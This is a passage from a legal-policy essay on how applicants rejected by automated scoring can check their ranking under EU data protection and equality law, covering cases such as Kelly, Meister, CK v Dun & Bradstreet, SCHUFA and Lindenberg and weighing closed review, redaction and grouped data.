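The case returned to Dublin, where Hedigan (2012), in *Kelly -v- National University of Ireland & Anor*, made the High Court's earlier conclusion final. He held that the other applicants' right to confidentiality outweighed Kelly's right to see the unredacted documents. He explained little about how he had weighed the two rights, beyond finding that nothing in the EU ruling called for a different result.

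Kelly's case was a poor test of where that balance should lie. UCD eventually offered places to all six men, including Kelly, who turned his down, and Hedigan thought the dispute involved only hurt feelings. A judge might weigh confidentiality differently if a university had rejected every man or if the marking sheets contained unexplained changes.

The dispute also shows how long a person can spend seeking evidence that someone else holds. According to Echo Live's *Teacher suing UCD over gender discrimination claim*, Kelly was back in the High Court in 2026. UCD had answered five of his twenty written questions and said a court had required it to answer only those. The judge set the main hearing for July 2027, more than 25 years after Kelly's interview.

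### Meister's request for the successful candidate's file

Galina Meister received even less information than Kelly. She was born in 1961 and had a Russian engineering degree that Germany recognised as equivalent to a German one. She applied to a German company, Speech Design, for a job as an experienced software developer. The company rejected her without an interview, published a similar advertisement, and rejected her again, giving no reasons either time. She sued for discrimination based on sex, age and ethnic origin, and asked for the file of the person hired so that she could show she was better qualified.

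In *Galina Meister v Speech Design Carrier Systems GmbH* (2012), the Court of Justice followed its ruling in Kelly's case and held that a rejected applicant who plausibly meets the advertised requirements has no right under EU law even to learn whether the employer hired someone else. But it specified that an employer's refusal to give any access to information may be one of the facts from which a national court presumes discrimination. The German court could also consider that Speech Design did not dispute Meister's expertise yet had not interviewed her after either advertisement, and national law could allow her to use statistical evidence.

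Germany's Federal Labour Court applied the ruling in April 2013. It held that unsuccessful applicants have no right to know whether the employer hired someone else or which criteria it used, according to the law firm GÖRG's *Employers are under no obligation to inform unsuccessful candidates* (2013).

Both EU rulings predate the GDPR and concern equality law, so they don't limit what Rana can learn about the logic of an automated decision under Article 15(1)(h). But they make it hard for her to argue that EU equality law entitles her to the fifth candidate's record. They also give employers a reason to explain something, because Speech Design told Meister nothing and that silence could count against it. If Rana's firm tells her that she missed a place by one test point, she can't easily claim that it refused her all information, and the firm still hasn't shown her anyone else's file.

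The risk of an adverse inference therefore works well against firms that stay silent, but it does little about hidden bias. A biased firm could reduce that risk by giving Rana an accurate counterfactual, while the evidence of bias stayed in the other applicants' files. If she established enough facts to shift the burden of proof, perhaps with statistics on how the firm marks men and women, the firm would have to show that it had treated her equally. It would probably need the successful applicants' records for that, and a judge would then have to decide who could read them.

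## The view that a court or regulator should look instead

A judge or a data protection regulator could read the winners' files without showing them to Rana. A careful reader would find that the fifth candidate's experience was mistyped as 76, and the firm would disclose a former employer's opinion of that candidate only to an official bound to secrecy. People who favour closed review accept that Rana's own data cannot show whether the firm ranked her correctly, but they don't think she has to check the ranking herself.

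In Kelly's case, the EU's judges left it to an Irish court to weigh the other applicants' confidentiality. In February 2025, they gave national courts and regulators a more definite task, in a dispute that began with a phone contract costing €10 a month.

### CK's phone contract

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused to sign or renew a contract with a woman whom the Court of Justice calls CK. A credit bureau, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), had used an automated assessment to rate her as not creditworthy enough for the €10 monthly payment. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about how the assessment worked.

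D&B challenged the order, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling CK anything more. It had already given her a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court decided that she could not understand from this how D&B had forecast her behaviour.

That decision was final, but CK still received nothing. The City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, turned her down because it thought D&B had complied with the law, although D&B had added nothing since the ruling. CK went to Vienna's Administrative Court, which found that the score D&B had shown her indicated very good credit standing, whereas the profile behind the refusal rated her unable to afford €10 a month.

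### How other people's scores could test an explanation

The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what D&B would have to disclose. The expert's minimum list had four items, each of which has an equivalent in Rana's case:

| What CK should receive | The equivalent for Rana |
|---|---|
| The personal data used to form each factor | Her test paper, career history and reference |
| The formula | 0.5 × test + 0.3 × experience + 0.2 × reference |
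| The value given to her for each factor | 70, 80 and 60 |
| The intervals within which different data get the same value | The range of careers that earn an experience mark of 80 |

None of this involves anyone else's data. But D&B had apparently given CK false information once, and she could not tell from such a list whether it was doing so again. The expert therefore wanted D&B to add the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and the six months after it scored CK.

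Suppose a credit bureau rates two facts about each person out of 100 and tells everyone that the two count equally. Someone rated 90 and 30 should then score 60, and so should someone rated 30 and 90. If the bureau's records show that the first person scored 72 and the second 48, its description is false, because the real weights are 0.7 and 0.3. A person rated 50 on both facts would score 50 under either set of weights, so she could not discover this from her own file.

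The check works only if each person's ratings appear beside the score. Showing only the scores would expose those people less, but it would be much weaker evidence.

The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what should happen when a person who requests an explanation can verify it only with other people's protected data. It suggested a "black box", in which only an authority or a court would receive the data and would independently check the data's accuracy. It also asked what rights the person should have while excluded from this process, and whether she should at least receive the data in pseudonymised form.

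### The explanation owed to CK

The Court of Justice suspended CK's case until it had decided another case about credit scores. The phone operator, not D&B, had refused CK a contract, and Article 22 of the GDPR covers only automated decisions. Credit bureaus could therefore say that they supplied a number and left the decision to their customers. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, describes how banks in Germany referred rejected people to the bureau, which referred them back to the bank.

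The Court closed this gap in December 2023 in *SCHUFA Holding*, a case about Germany's best-known credit bureau. According to a later summary by Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party's action depends decisively on the result and the person is significantly affected. A credit bureau can therefore owe an explanation for a refusal that someone else issued.

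The Court of Justice then required D&B to explain its procedure and principles to CK concisely and intelligibly, which ruled out both a complex formula and a description of every step. D&B could not use the complexity of its calculations as an excuse for not explaining them. The Court added that CK's general right of access covered the profile D&B had actually used, and that D&B had to explain why that profile differed from the good score it had shown her.

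This gave CK a lot, but it did not include the test the Vienna court had proposed, under which an explanation would count as meaningful only if the person could determine that it was accurate. The Court of Justice required the explanation to be relevant, clear and easy to understand, but did not mention the person being able to verify it. It noted only that people can check their own data under the general right of access. In the example with the false weights, a person could receive a clear explanation, confirm that both of her ratings were right and still have no way to detect the lie.

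### A procedure borrowed from civil trials

For the protected data, the Court relied on its March 2023 judgment in *Norra Stockholm Bygg*. Two Swedish companies were arguing over payment for building work, and one of them wanted a register showing when workers had been on the site. The workers had no part in the dispute. The Court held that a judge may require such personal data to be handed to the court so that the judge can weigh everyone's interests in full knowledge of the facts. The judge may then let the opposing party see all or part of the data, but only as much as that party needs for an effective remedy and a fair trial, which Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees.

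Jean Richard de la Tour, the Advocate General who advised the Court in CK's case, argued that this reasoning could apply in full to requests for an explanation, since giving one person everything may infringe somebody else's rights there too. The Court of Justice agreed, and turned what had been an option for judges into a duty for controllers. A controller that believes an explanation would contain third parties' protected data or trade secrets must provide that information to the competent regulator or court, which decides how much the person who asked may see.

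The Court also rejected an Austrian law that, as a rule, denied people access to their data if access would compromise a business or trade secret. It held that a member state cannot decide in advance which interest prevails. A law that always withheld rivals' marks from the person asking would presumably fail for the same reason. A law that always required their disclosure might also fail, at least if the person relied on the GDPR and not on a separate right like the one Italian candidates have.

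The Swedish procedure fits Rana's situation less well than the Advocate General suggests. The Swedish companies were already in court, with a judge who knew what each side wanted. Rana has only written to the firm. The Court did not specify whether a controller must go to the regulator as soon as it withholds something, or may wait until the person who made the request complains. If it may wait, a firm that doesn't mention what it left out might never face a review, because Rana would not know to complain.

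The firm could also argue that it has nothing to hand over. The duty covers information that the controller would otherwise have to give the asker, and the Court suggested that a counterfactual might be a sufficient explanation. If the firm only has to tell Rana "one more test point", the duty does not cover the fifth candidate's record. Rana could reply that the procedure actually applied to her was a ranking, so the scores that set the cutoff are part of it. I think she has the better argument, but the Court did not have to consider it because CK was not competing for a limited number of contracts.

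Even if the file reaches a regulator, the official may not check it for mistakes. The Vienna court had asked about a reviewer who checks whether third parties' data are accurate, but the Court described one who weighs interests and decides the extent of access. An official could decide that Rana may not see the fifth candidate's file without checking any of the scores in it. Article 58 of the GDPR entitles regulators to all the personal data and information they need for their tasks, so they could check the scores, but the Court did not tell them to do so.

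### What the excluded person can do

The Court answered the Vienna court's question about the rights of the person denied access to the material together with several other questions, and its reply covers only who receives the material and who weighs the interests. The judgment does not settle whether Rana could demand a summary of what she may not see, put questions to the firm through the reviewer, or send an expert to read the files on her behalf.

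A reviewer working alone may miss what an opponent would notice. Suppose the fifth candidate claimed three years in a job that lasted one. Rana worked there too and knows how long the candidate stayed, but she doesn't know about the claim. An official reading the file would see the claim but have no reason to doubt it.

CK's experience supports the objection. The City Council of Vienna accepted that D&B had complied, even though the company had supplied nothing new. The contradiction between her two scores came out in proceedings that CK had brought, before a court that appointed an expert. She contributed the fact that a company had refused her a €10 contract, which was hard to reconcile with a very good score. An official reading only D&B's account of its method would have had less reason to be suspicious.

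EU trade secrets law allows a less drastic form of secrecy. In lawsuits over the misuse of a trade secret, a 2016 directive lets courts restrict documents and hearings to a small group, but it must include at least one individual from each side and that side's lawyers. Everyone involved remains bound to secrecy after the case ends. The Vienna court cited this directive in its questions, though it does not govern requests for an explanation.

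Copying the procedure for trade secrets exactly would not suit Rana's case. If a company's employee reads a competitor's formula and keeps it secret, the competitor loses little. But reading a reference about someone she knows would do harm even if Rana never repeated it. A court could let only her lawyer or an expert see the evidence. They could question the firm's figures, but couldn't ask her about the details that only she would recognise as false.

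Partial disclosure answers more of the objection. Under *Norra Stockholm Bygg*, a judge can review all of the data and then release some of it. A reviewer who found the typing error could tell Rana that, with the correct marks, she would have come fifth. She would learn that the fifth candidate's true score was lower than hers, but nothing about the reference. She could then contest the decision.

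If the reviewer finds no error, Rana learns only that, and she can't tell whether the review was thorough. The reviewer could reduce this problem without harming the winners by describing the work. For example, the reviewer could say that an official compared the top six applicants' marks with the original documents and redid the sums. The Court's ruling doesn't require such a statement, but it would be a sensible minimum when a regulator asks someone to accept a result on trust.

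Secrecy rules help the winners more than they help Rana. Article 54 of the GDPR binds a regulator's members and staff to professional secrecy during and after their time in office. For the fifth candidate, a few officials with that duty are much safer readers than thirty-five rejected applicants without it. But the duty does not make the officials more likely to find a mistake.

### Proving that a score led to a refusal

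Rana knows that the firm's program rejected her, but people refused credit often cannot show what role a score played. Courts have had to decide how much these applicants must prove before anyone owes them an explanation or has any reason to give protected material to a reviewer.

On 11 June 2026, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof ruled that the mere possibility of harm from an automated decision did not give a man a right to an explanation. He had asked an Austrian credit bureau for his data in 2021. A mail-order company had looked up his score in 2019, and a poor score could automatically stop a customer from paying by invoice or in instalments. A lower court thought this was enough to entitle him to an explanation. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned its decision because the lower court had not established that any particular automated decision had affected him.

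Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the Bundesgerichtshof, also requires a real effect but has made one easier to prove. On 21 October 2026 it decided four cases against SCHUFA. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the leading case, in which the bureau had sent a man a table of the scores it had passed to companies over the previous year. For enquiries from one bank, the stated probability that he would meet his obligations ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, and the letter did not explain why.

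The judges held that a claimant must show that the bureau sent a score to a company and that the company made an unfavourable decision about a contract at around the same time. A court will then presume that the score was decisive unless the bureau casts doubt on this. They reasoned that the claimant, the bureau and the bank each hold part of the information, and that the right would be worthless if the claimant had to prove what happened inside the bank.

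If the score was decisive, SCHUFA has to explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed the types against each other. It must also address obvious questions, such as why the scores differed so widely. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the judges rejected the bureau's general claim that such an explanation would reveal a protected algorithm. Following the ruling in CK's case, they held that a court or regulator must weigh a trade secret against the claimant's interests.

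SCHUFA nevertheless won all four appeals. The judges found that parts of the claims were too vague, and that the appeal court in Dresden was wrong to treat the actual effect of the scores as irrelevant. The Dresden court must now rehear the cases and determine, among other things, whether SCHUFA passes on its "base score", since a score that the bureau calculates only for the consumer's information would not affect any contract.

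The cases were about trade secrets, and other people's data was only a side issue. Rijo explains that SCHUFA compares each person with statistical groups of people who had similar data in the past. It can describe how it weighs missed payments against the length of a credit history without exposing anyone in those groups. But the judges also decided that the GDPR gives no right to information about a scoring model's scientific soundness. Testing that requires knowing how the people in the groups repaid their debts. The claimants can therefore learn how SCHUFA reached a score, but someone with access to many people's records has to check whether such scores are reliable. Germany's data protection statute has contained a new provision on scoring since 20 November 2026, so the position may be different for later scores.

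Hubrig objects that people can now look inside the system only after losing a loan or a flat because of it. The objection is fair when the rule is applied to credit scores, which exist before any application and may contain errors that the person could have corrected in time. It is weaker for rankings like Rana's, because her rank did not exist until the firm compared the forty applicants.

A right to have judges weigh the interests also depends on judges being willing to do it. Three weeks before the SCHUFA judgments, Janal (2026), in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*, argued that Germany's civil courts had mostly kept their old positions despite the EU rulings and found new arguments for them. The Federal Court's judgments lend this some support, because they name six higher regional courts that had demanded too much proof from claimants.

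### Whether the reviewer's file stays closed

Closed review protects the fifth candidate only if the file stays with the reviewer. A regulator that handles Rana's complaint will have a file with her name on it, and she might ask for a copy. In November 2026, the Court of Justice decided what she could get from that file.

Joachim Lindenberg, a German journalist who blogs about data protection, brought the case. In May 2022 he complained about a company to the Bavarian regulator for the private sector, which found breaches and threatened the company with a formal warning. He then asked for a copy of all the data about him in the complaint file. The regulator refused, citing a Bavarian law that excluded any right of access to a supervisory authority's files. Rijo (2026) reports in *Bavaria's data watchdog faces November 5 EU ruling on access requests* that the regulator opened the file to him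 in 2024 without admitting that it had to. Lindenberg continued his lawsuit to establish the principle.

The regulator argued that it supervised controllers and was not one itself. The Court disagreed. *EuGH* (Albrecht, 2026) quotes its reasoning that complainants would otherwise lose all their GDPR rights over the data a regulator holds about them, and that regulators would escape the rules on purpose limitation, data minimisation and security. The Court also held that Bavaria's complete exclusion breached the GDPR. *Auskunft auch von der Aufsicht* (Pfitzer, 2026) reports that the Court accepted protecting third parties as a legitimate aim, but found that authorities can achieve it by redacting or anonymising those parties' data.

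The Court confirmed that the right of access covers a person's own data, not everything in a case file. Its Advocate General, Rimvydas Norkus, had drawn the same limit in April, as MLex's *EU data watchdogs must grant GDPR access rights in complaint cases* (2026) reported. Most of the fifth candidate's file therefore stays closed to Rana. The candidate's marks and reference are not about her, so she could not obtain them merely because the firm had sent them to the regulator.

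The firm's covering letter is a more likely source of leaks. Pfitzer notes that a company's statements about the complainant probably count as the complainant's personal data, though the Court did not expressly decide which parts of a company's submission the complainant may see. If the firm tells the regulator that Rana finished 0.4 points behind the last successful applicant, that sentence is about both of them. An official might black out the other person's score but leave in the 0.4. Rana knows she scored 71.0, so she can work out that the cutoff was 71.4.

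The ruling should help the fifth candidate too. It concerned a complainant's data, but a regulator that receives a rival's file also stores and uses the rival's data, so by the same reasoning it is probably the controller of that data. It would have to ask the firm for no more than it needs and keep the file secure. The candidate could ask what data the regulator holds about them and have errors corrected.

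Article 41 of the Charter gives people a separate right to see the file when an EU body handles proceedings that concern them, subject to legitimate confidentiality. *EU General Court confirms Charter right of access to file* (LexisNexis, 2025) reports that in July 2025 the EU's General Court overturned the European Data Protection Board's refusal to give a complainant access to the file behind a decision on Facebook. The Board coordinates national regulators. If they disagreed about an automated decision and the dispute reached the Board, an asker might see more than the GDPR alone would allow. Rana's complaint about one local employer is unlikely to reach the Board.

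### Workload and delay

Closed review moves work from thirty-five rejected applicants to a public office, and regulators are already busy. The regulator in the German state of Lower Saxony received 4,022 complaints in 2025, about 70% more than the year before, according to DataAgenda's *NewsBox Datenschutz* (2026). One reason is that chatbots now write complaints for people. Checking a ranking takes much longer than checking whether a company answered a letter, because someone has to obtain several people's files and compare them.

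A regulator may also be entitled to do very little. In March 2026 a higher court in North Rhine-Westphalia held that supervisory authorities do not usually have to investigate the facts extensively and that complainants must substantiate their complaints, according to a digest of recent cases by the Bavarian Data Protection Commissioner (2026). This makes Rana's problem nearly circular, since she needs the regulator to examine evidence she can't see, but it can decline to investigate far unless she provides evidence.

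In the German SCHUFA judgments, the judges presumed a link that the claimant could not prove because other people held the information. Similarly, a regulator or court could treat Rana's narrow defeat and the firm's refusal to show how it had checked the marks as reason enough to inspect the top six files. No court has yet applied the presumption to errors in a rival's record.

In Lindenberg's case, Pfitzer reports, the Court of Justice responded to complaints about workload by holding that member states must give their regulators enough resources to answer access requests, and that regulators can refuse or charge for requests that are manifestly unfounded or excessive. The ruling prevents a regulator from using its workload as an excuse to refuse everyone, but it doesn't provide the staff needed to handle the requests.

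The disputes that produced these rulings all lasted for years:

| Person | Starting point | Latest ruling | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| CK | Court decision, October 2019 | February 2025 | 5 years 4 months |
| Austrian mail-order customer | Access request, April 2021 | June 2026 | 5 years 2 months |
| Lindenberg | Access request, October 2022 | November 2026 | 4 years |
| Leading SCHUFA claimant | Bureau's letter, October 2023 | October 2026 | 3 years |

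Test cases that reach the highest courts take longer than ordinary complaints, and some of these years were spent on questions that are now settled. Even so, at this pace a traineeship would end long before Rana got an answer. In 2025 the Council of the EU published a draft regulation that was meant to get regulators to finish investigations within a reasonable time, but it concerned cross-border cases, and Rana's is not one.

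New rules on abusive requests could add another stage. In March 2026 the Court of Justice held that even a person's first access request can be excessive if made with abusive intent, according to another digest by the Bavarian Data Protection Commissioner (2026). The law firm Arthur Cox's *Brillen Rottler*, named after the company in that case, stresses that a controller needs clear, documented evidence of abuse before it can refuse. The Digital Omnibus proposal would amend the GDPR's rule on excessive requests to restrict requests made for purposes beyond data protection. If it passes, Rana's firm could object to her request on that ground, and the regulator would have to settle the objection before considering who should see the winners' files.

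Closed review does have one practical advantage over answering each applicant separately. A regulator could check the winners' marks once and tell all thirty-five rejected applicants whether the cutoff was right, so only one official would open the fifth candidate's file, and only once. But the regulator would have to act before the traineeships began, and nothing currently requires it to.

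## The view that redacted or grouped information is enough

Rana's firm could let her check the ranking without waiting for a regulator. On the day it rejects her, it could send her the winners' marks with the names removed:

| Winner | Test | Experience | Reference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84 | 80 | 75 | 81.0 |
| B | 78 | 82 | 70 | 77.6 |
| C | 80 | 75 | 65 | 75.5 |
| D | 70 | 77 | 72 | 72.5 |
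| E | 74 | 76 | 58 | 71.4 |

With this list, Rana can redo the sums and confirm that five people scored above her 71.0. She could not spot a typing error from the list, such as a wrong 76 for E's experience, but she could ask the firm to check row E against the original file. The firm could do this without telling her who E is.

People who favour this approach point out that a name is not an input to the formula. Most people who contest a ranking need to know how the others fared but not who they were. Paswan wanted the marks of the people appointed as tax inspectors, and a list without names would have given him those. Kelly wanted to know whether interviewers had marked women more generously for the same answers, which does not depend on who the women were. A firm that can separate the results from the people can let Rana contest the decision without exposing the winners. Whether it can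 depends on how much it removes and what the reader already knows.

### Removing names

Irish freedom of information law requires public bodies to release a redacted copy of a protected record if this is practicable and the copy would not be misleading. Stephen Rafferty, a senior investigator at the Office of the Information Commissioner, which reviews refusals, reached opposite results in two disputes about job applicants that he decided a week apart in June 2025.

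In *Mr X and Maynooth University* (2025), an unsuccessful applicant asked for redacted CVs and cover letters from the other people interviewed, to see whether they had the required experience. The university refused to release any of the thirteen records. Its recruitment manager had tried to identify candidates from redacted copies. A job title in one application had led the manager to a company's organisation chart, which named the person in each post. The decision does not state how many candidates the manager identified.

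The applicant sent in his own CV and letter to show what he thought should be removed. Rafferty had no doubt that some of the applicant's colleagues would still recognise him. He also thought that removing enough to prevent recognition would give a misleading picture of what the selection panel had considered, and he upheld the refusal.

*Mr C and Financial Services and Pensions Ombudsman* (2025) concerned a shortlisting sheet covering 120 candidates. The ombudsman's office had released part of it but blacked out three columns. Two recorded yes or no for whether each candidate had a relevant degree and a mediation qualification, and the third named the qualifications. Staff searched LinkedIn for some of the qualifications and reported that they could identify "a number of" candidates. Rafferty left the search details out of the decision to avoid disclosing protected information, so the number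 is not public.

Rafferty ordered the release of all three columns. He found that the staff had used facts the requester did not have, such as candidates' right to work in Ireland and whether they already worked for the ombudsman. The requester had listed ten qualifications in his application, but the sheet showed only one, and he said he would hardly recognise his own entry.

Rafferty also reasoned that a matching LinkedIn profile would not prove that its owner had applied, and that people who post their degrees online have already made them public. He is right about proof, since many people hold the same degree. But a correct match could reveal that someone applied for a particular job and how the assessors rated them, neither of which their LinkedIn profile shows.

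### Why small pools defeat redaction

A CV is easier to recognise than a degree title because it contains many quasi-identifiers, which are facts that identify someone only in combination. Suppose the applicants to Rana's firm have degrees in five subjects, come from eight former employers and graduated in four different years. If these facts are evenly spread and unrelated to each other, there are 5 × 8 × 4 = 160 possible combinations. The chance that none of the other 39 applicants shares a given person's combination is:

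(159/160)³⁹ = 0.78

About 31 of the forty applicants would therefore be the only person with their combination. The same calculation for shorter lists of facts, and for a pool as large as the ombudsman's, gives:

| Facts left in the list | Unique among 40 applicants | Unique among 120 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | 0 | 0 |
| Degree and employer | 15 | 6 |
| Degree, employer and year | 31 | 57 |

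These figures are only a guide, because real applicants would be less evenly spread. But they suggest that removing one more fact can protect people better than having a much larger pool of applicants. Leaving out the year cuts the share of unique applicants from 78% to 37%, while tripling the number of applicants cuts it only to 47%.

A reader can identify the person behind a unique row only if they also know these facts about that person and have reason to think that the person is on the list. Rana may meet both conditions, since the firm publishes its new trainees' names, and hearing in conversation that one of them got a test mark of 74 would point her to row E.

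The Irish office has refused access to redacted records before when there were few candidates. In *Mr X and Health Service Executive*, a hospital had interviewed five people, including the man who asked for the score sheets and interview notes. Rafferty decided that removing the names would not hide the other four. In *Mr A and Commission for Communications Regulation (ComReg)* (2020), he accepted that few people had applied and that their qualifications and past jobs could together identify them. He suggested that public bodies could provide some openness in other ways, such as publishing their selection procedures, giving feedback and offering appeals.

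The number of people that redacted or grouped information could describe depends on who reads it. In *Decision 015/2020* (2020), the Scottish Information Commissioner considered a request for the names of the degrees held by people whom Moray Council had shortlisted as health and safety advisers. The council argued that members of a small profession would recognise each other. The Commissioner noted that the professional body had over 4,000 members in Scotland, 300 of them in the Highlands and Islands, and found no realistic prospect that anyone would be identified. The council had to release the names of the degrees.

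That count applies to a stranger, who doesn't know which of the 4,000 applied. A colleague who knows that one adviser has been looking for a new job starts with a much smaller pool. The Commissioner answered that people who already know someone was shortlisted don't need the list to find out. This is reasonable for degree titles, because the colleague would learn little else, but with Rana's list the colleague would also learn the person's marks.

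The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has also treated ordinary qualifications differently from fuller accounts of a career. In *Leicester City Council (Decision Notice)* (2009), it decided that the council could give an employee who had applied unsuccessfully for a job some of his rivals' experience and qualifications in anonymised form. But it refused a request for redacted job applications that it held itself. It observed that applications include examples of how candidates have dealt with particular issues. Someone who was present might recognise such an example even with every name removed.

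### Replacing names with codes

The letters A to E in Rana's list are codes, which can connect several documents about the same person, as simply omitting names cannot. Rana could follow E from a marked test paper to the final score and refer to E when asking for a correction. But this link also makes a leak worse, because anyone who recognises E in one document can read everything else filed under that code. The codes should be ones that nobody else knows, unlike the roll numbers in the SEBI case.

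A firm can use new codes for each answer, but this fails if two answers contain the same distinctive figure. Suppose Rana receives the winners' marks and scores, and another rejected applicant receives the winners' scores and former employers under different codes. Because only one winner scored 71.4, the two applicants can compare lists and work out which employer gave E the reference mark of 58.

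Codes are more useful for checking credit scores, a possibility that the Vienna court raised in CK's case. The other people would usually be strangers to her, and the bureau could list their ratings and scores without their dates of birth, addresses and other details. She would still have to trust the bureau not to pick only the rows that supported its account, so someone independent should select them.

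### Summarising a rival's file in neutral terms

Companies that bid for public contracts are in a similar position to Rana, because each bid's success depends on how the others score. In 2019 Poland's water management authority invited bids to develop environmental projects for certain river basins. Price counted for 40% of the score, the project design for 42% and the bidder's description of how it would do the work for 18%. Antea offered a lower price than CDM Smith, but CDM Smith scored higher on quality and won.

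Antea asked to see its rivals' designs and their lists of past work, proposed staff and subcontractors. The authority had accepted the rivals' claims that these were trade secrets. It argued, among other things, that competitors might recruit any experts whose names it released.

In *C-54/21 Antea Polska and Others v. Państwowe Gospodarstwo Wodne Wody Polskie* (2022), the Court of Justice held that a public authority must require bidders to show that information is confidential. If the authority withholds information, it must explain why and give the losing bidder the "essential content" in a neutral form, as far as it can without revealing the protected details. For example, it could summarise parts of the winning bid or ask the winner for a version without the confidential material. The Court reasoned that losing bidders cannot use their right to a review without enough information to tell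 whether the decision contains errors.

How much a losing bidder should receive depends on the type of information:

| What the rival submitted | What the losing bidder should normally receive |
|---|---|
| Past work and references | At least the essential content |
| Names of experts and subcontractors | Possibly nothing, if naming them would harm commercial interests |
| Their qualifications and the size of the team, without names | At least the essential content |
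| Project design and working methods | At least the essential content |

The Court also rejected the opposite extreme, a national law that would make everything except trade secrets public. In *New CJEU case law against excessive disclosure*, Sanchez-Graells welcomed this because too much openness about bids can distort competition. He stressed that authorities must assess each case in detail, so preparing a summary takes more work than deleting names.

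According to the Court's press release, *The protection of confidentiality in the field of public procurement* (2022), a national court may let a bidder who receives the information too late bring a new challenge to the award. The time limit for that challenge starts only when the bidder has all the information that the authority wrongly withheld.

The judgment interprets procurement law, so it does not bind Rana's firm. Its test for secrecy also suits companies better than people, because it depends on whether information has commercial value outside the contract. A former employer's opinion of E has little commercial value, but it is private. The Court's reasoning about errors fits Rana's case better, since she too has a right to contest the decision and cannot see where it might have gone wrong.

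A neutral summary might tell Rana that the last successful candidate did better on the test and slightly worse on experience and references. She could then judge whether the decision made sense under the firm's criteria. But the firm would write the summary from its own records, so any error caused by the mistyped 76 would carry over. Neutral wording can also remove the details that would expose a false claim. If E had exaggerated the time spent at Rana's old workplace, a summary that mentioned only "three years in a similar role" would give her no reason to suspect it.

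### Score bands and distributions

The firm could give score bands instead of exact scores. With bands five points wide, it would tell Rana that she and the last successful candidate, E, both scored between 70 and 74.9. This hides E's score well, but Rana can't use it to check a gap of 0.4 points. A band narrow enough to separate 71.0 from 71.4 would reveal E's score almost exactly. Bands are therefore most useful for finding large mistakes, such as a score of 17 that should have been 71.

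A distribution also shows the number or percentage of people in each band. US lenders can use one when they disclose credit scores. According to the Federal Register, federal rules generally require a lender to send a "risk-based pricing notice" when it relies on a credit report to offer someone materially worse terms than many of its other customers get. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1022.74 Exceptions*, a lender can avoid sending this notice by giving everyone who requests credit their own score and showing how it compares with other people's. The lender can use a bar graph with at least six bars, each showing the percentage of consumers in one range of scores, or state how the score compares.

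Such a graph exposes almost nobody, because it covers everyone scored under the same model. A borrower who has always paid on time but appears in the lowest bar has good reason to suspect a mistake, and the notice must explain that they can dispute errors in their credit report. But they can't tell from the graph what terms the lender gave other people with the same score. The rule also concerns the price of credit, so a borrower the lender turns down gets a different notice.

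The same kind of graph works badly for forty applicants. The bar for scores from 70 to 74.9 would contain at least eight people, including D, E and Rana, so it would not show whether Rana finished behind E. The bar for 80 and above would contain only A, so anyone who knew that A came first would learn that A scored at least 80. Rana doesn't need that information to contest her result.

### Publishing the criteria after the selection

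An organisation can also explain its rules without releasing any applicant's data. France requires universities to do this for places offered through Parcoursup, a national online application platform. A student union had challenged a 2018 law that let only applicants ask how a university had assessed them, including any use of algorithms, and only after the university's decision.

In *Decision no. 2020-834 QPC of 3 April 2020*, France's Constitutional Council largely upheld the law because it protected the secrecy of admissions panels' deliberations. But the Council required each institution to publish a report, once the national selection is over, on the criteria it applied and how far it used algorithms, while respecting applicants' privacy. A rejected applicant can also ask for the criteria and methods used, including their weighting, and for the academic reasons behind the decision.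 Courses publish more than 11,000 such public reports a year, according to a government answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament.

Rejected applicants can use this information to check whether the reasons they received match the published criteria, but not whether the university applied the criteria equally to everyone or ranked applicants correctly. The Council nevertheless rejected the argument that the limits on access made legal challenges ineffective, noting that applicants can contest a refusal in court. It did not explain how they would find an error in the ranking. The Court of Justice took this difficulty more seriously in *Antea Polska*. The Council also relied on the fact that university staff assess applications and that an algorithm cannot make the decision alone. Rana's firm, by contrast, left the decision to a program.

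### Minimum group sizes

Average or median marks can reveal an individual's result if the group is very small. With one person, the median is that person's mark, and with two, either person can use it to work out the other's. Germany's pay transparency law therefore sets a minimum group size. An employee can ask for the median pay of colleagues of the other sex in the same or comparable work, but the figure must cover at least six people, according to *Das Entgelttransparenzgesetz*, a leaflet from the family ministry (BMFSFJ).

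The employer's choice of comparators can then decide whether the employee gets an answer. In *8 AZR 83/25* (2026), Germany's Federal Labour Court considered a request from a woman who sold software. At least six men at her site had the same role, but the company had placed all of them at higher job levels, which determined their pay ranges. It argued that they were not comparable and that the group was therefore too small. She replied that managers assigned the levels subjectively and that she did the same work. If she was right, she might have been unable to see the figures because of the unequal treatment she wanted to uncover.

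She also wanted the comparison to cover the company's other sites, which would have enlarged the group. The court held that the law covers only a single establishment and the last full calendar year before a request. In February 2026, it sent her claim for information about the men's 2018 pay back to a lower court, more than six years after she first asked for it.

Even when a group is large enough, a group figure can hide what the employee is looking for. Suppose six men earn €3,000, €3,100, €3,200, €3,400, €3,500 and €6,000 a month. The median is €3,300, so a woman earning €3,300 would see no gap, although one man earns almost twice as much as she does. The average of €3,700 would reveal a gap, but any five of the men could use it with their own pay to calculate the sixth man's.

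Several answers can also defeat a size limit that each of them meets. Suppose Rana's firm releases averages for groups of at least four. It tells one rejected applicant that the five winners averaged 75.6, and tells another that the four winners with degrees averaged 76.65. If the two applicants know that E is the only winner without a degree, they can subtract the totals:

5 × 75.6 − 4 × 76.65 = 71.4

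This is E's exact score. To prevent this, the firm would have to track what it had already released, as well as count the people in each new group.

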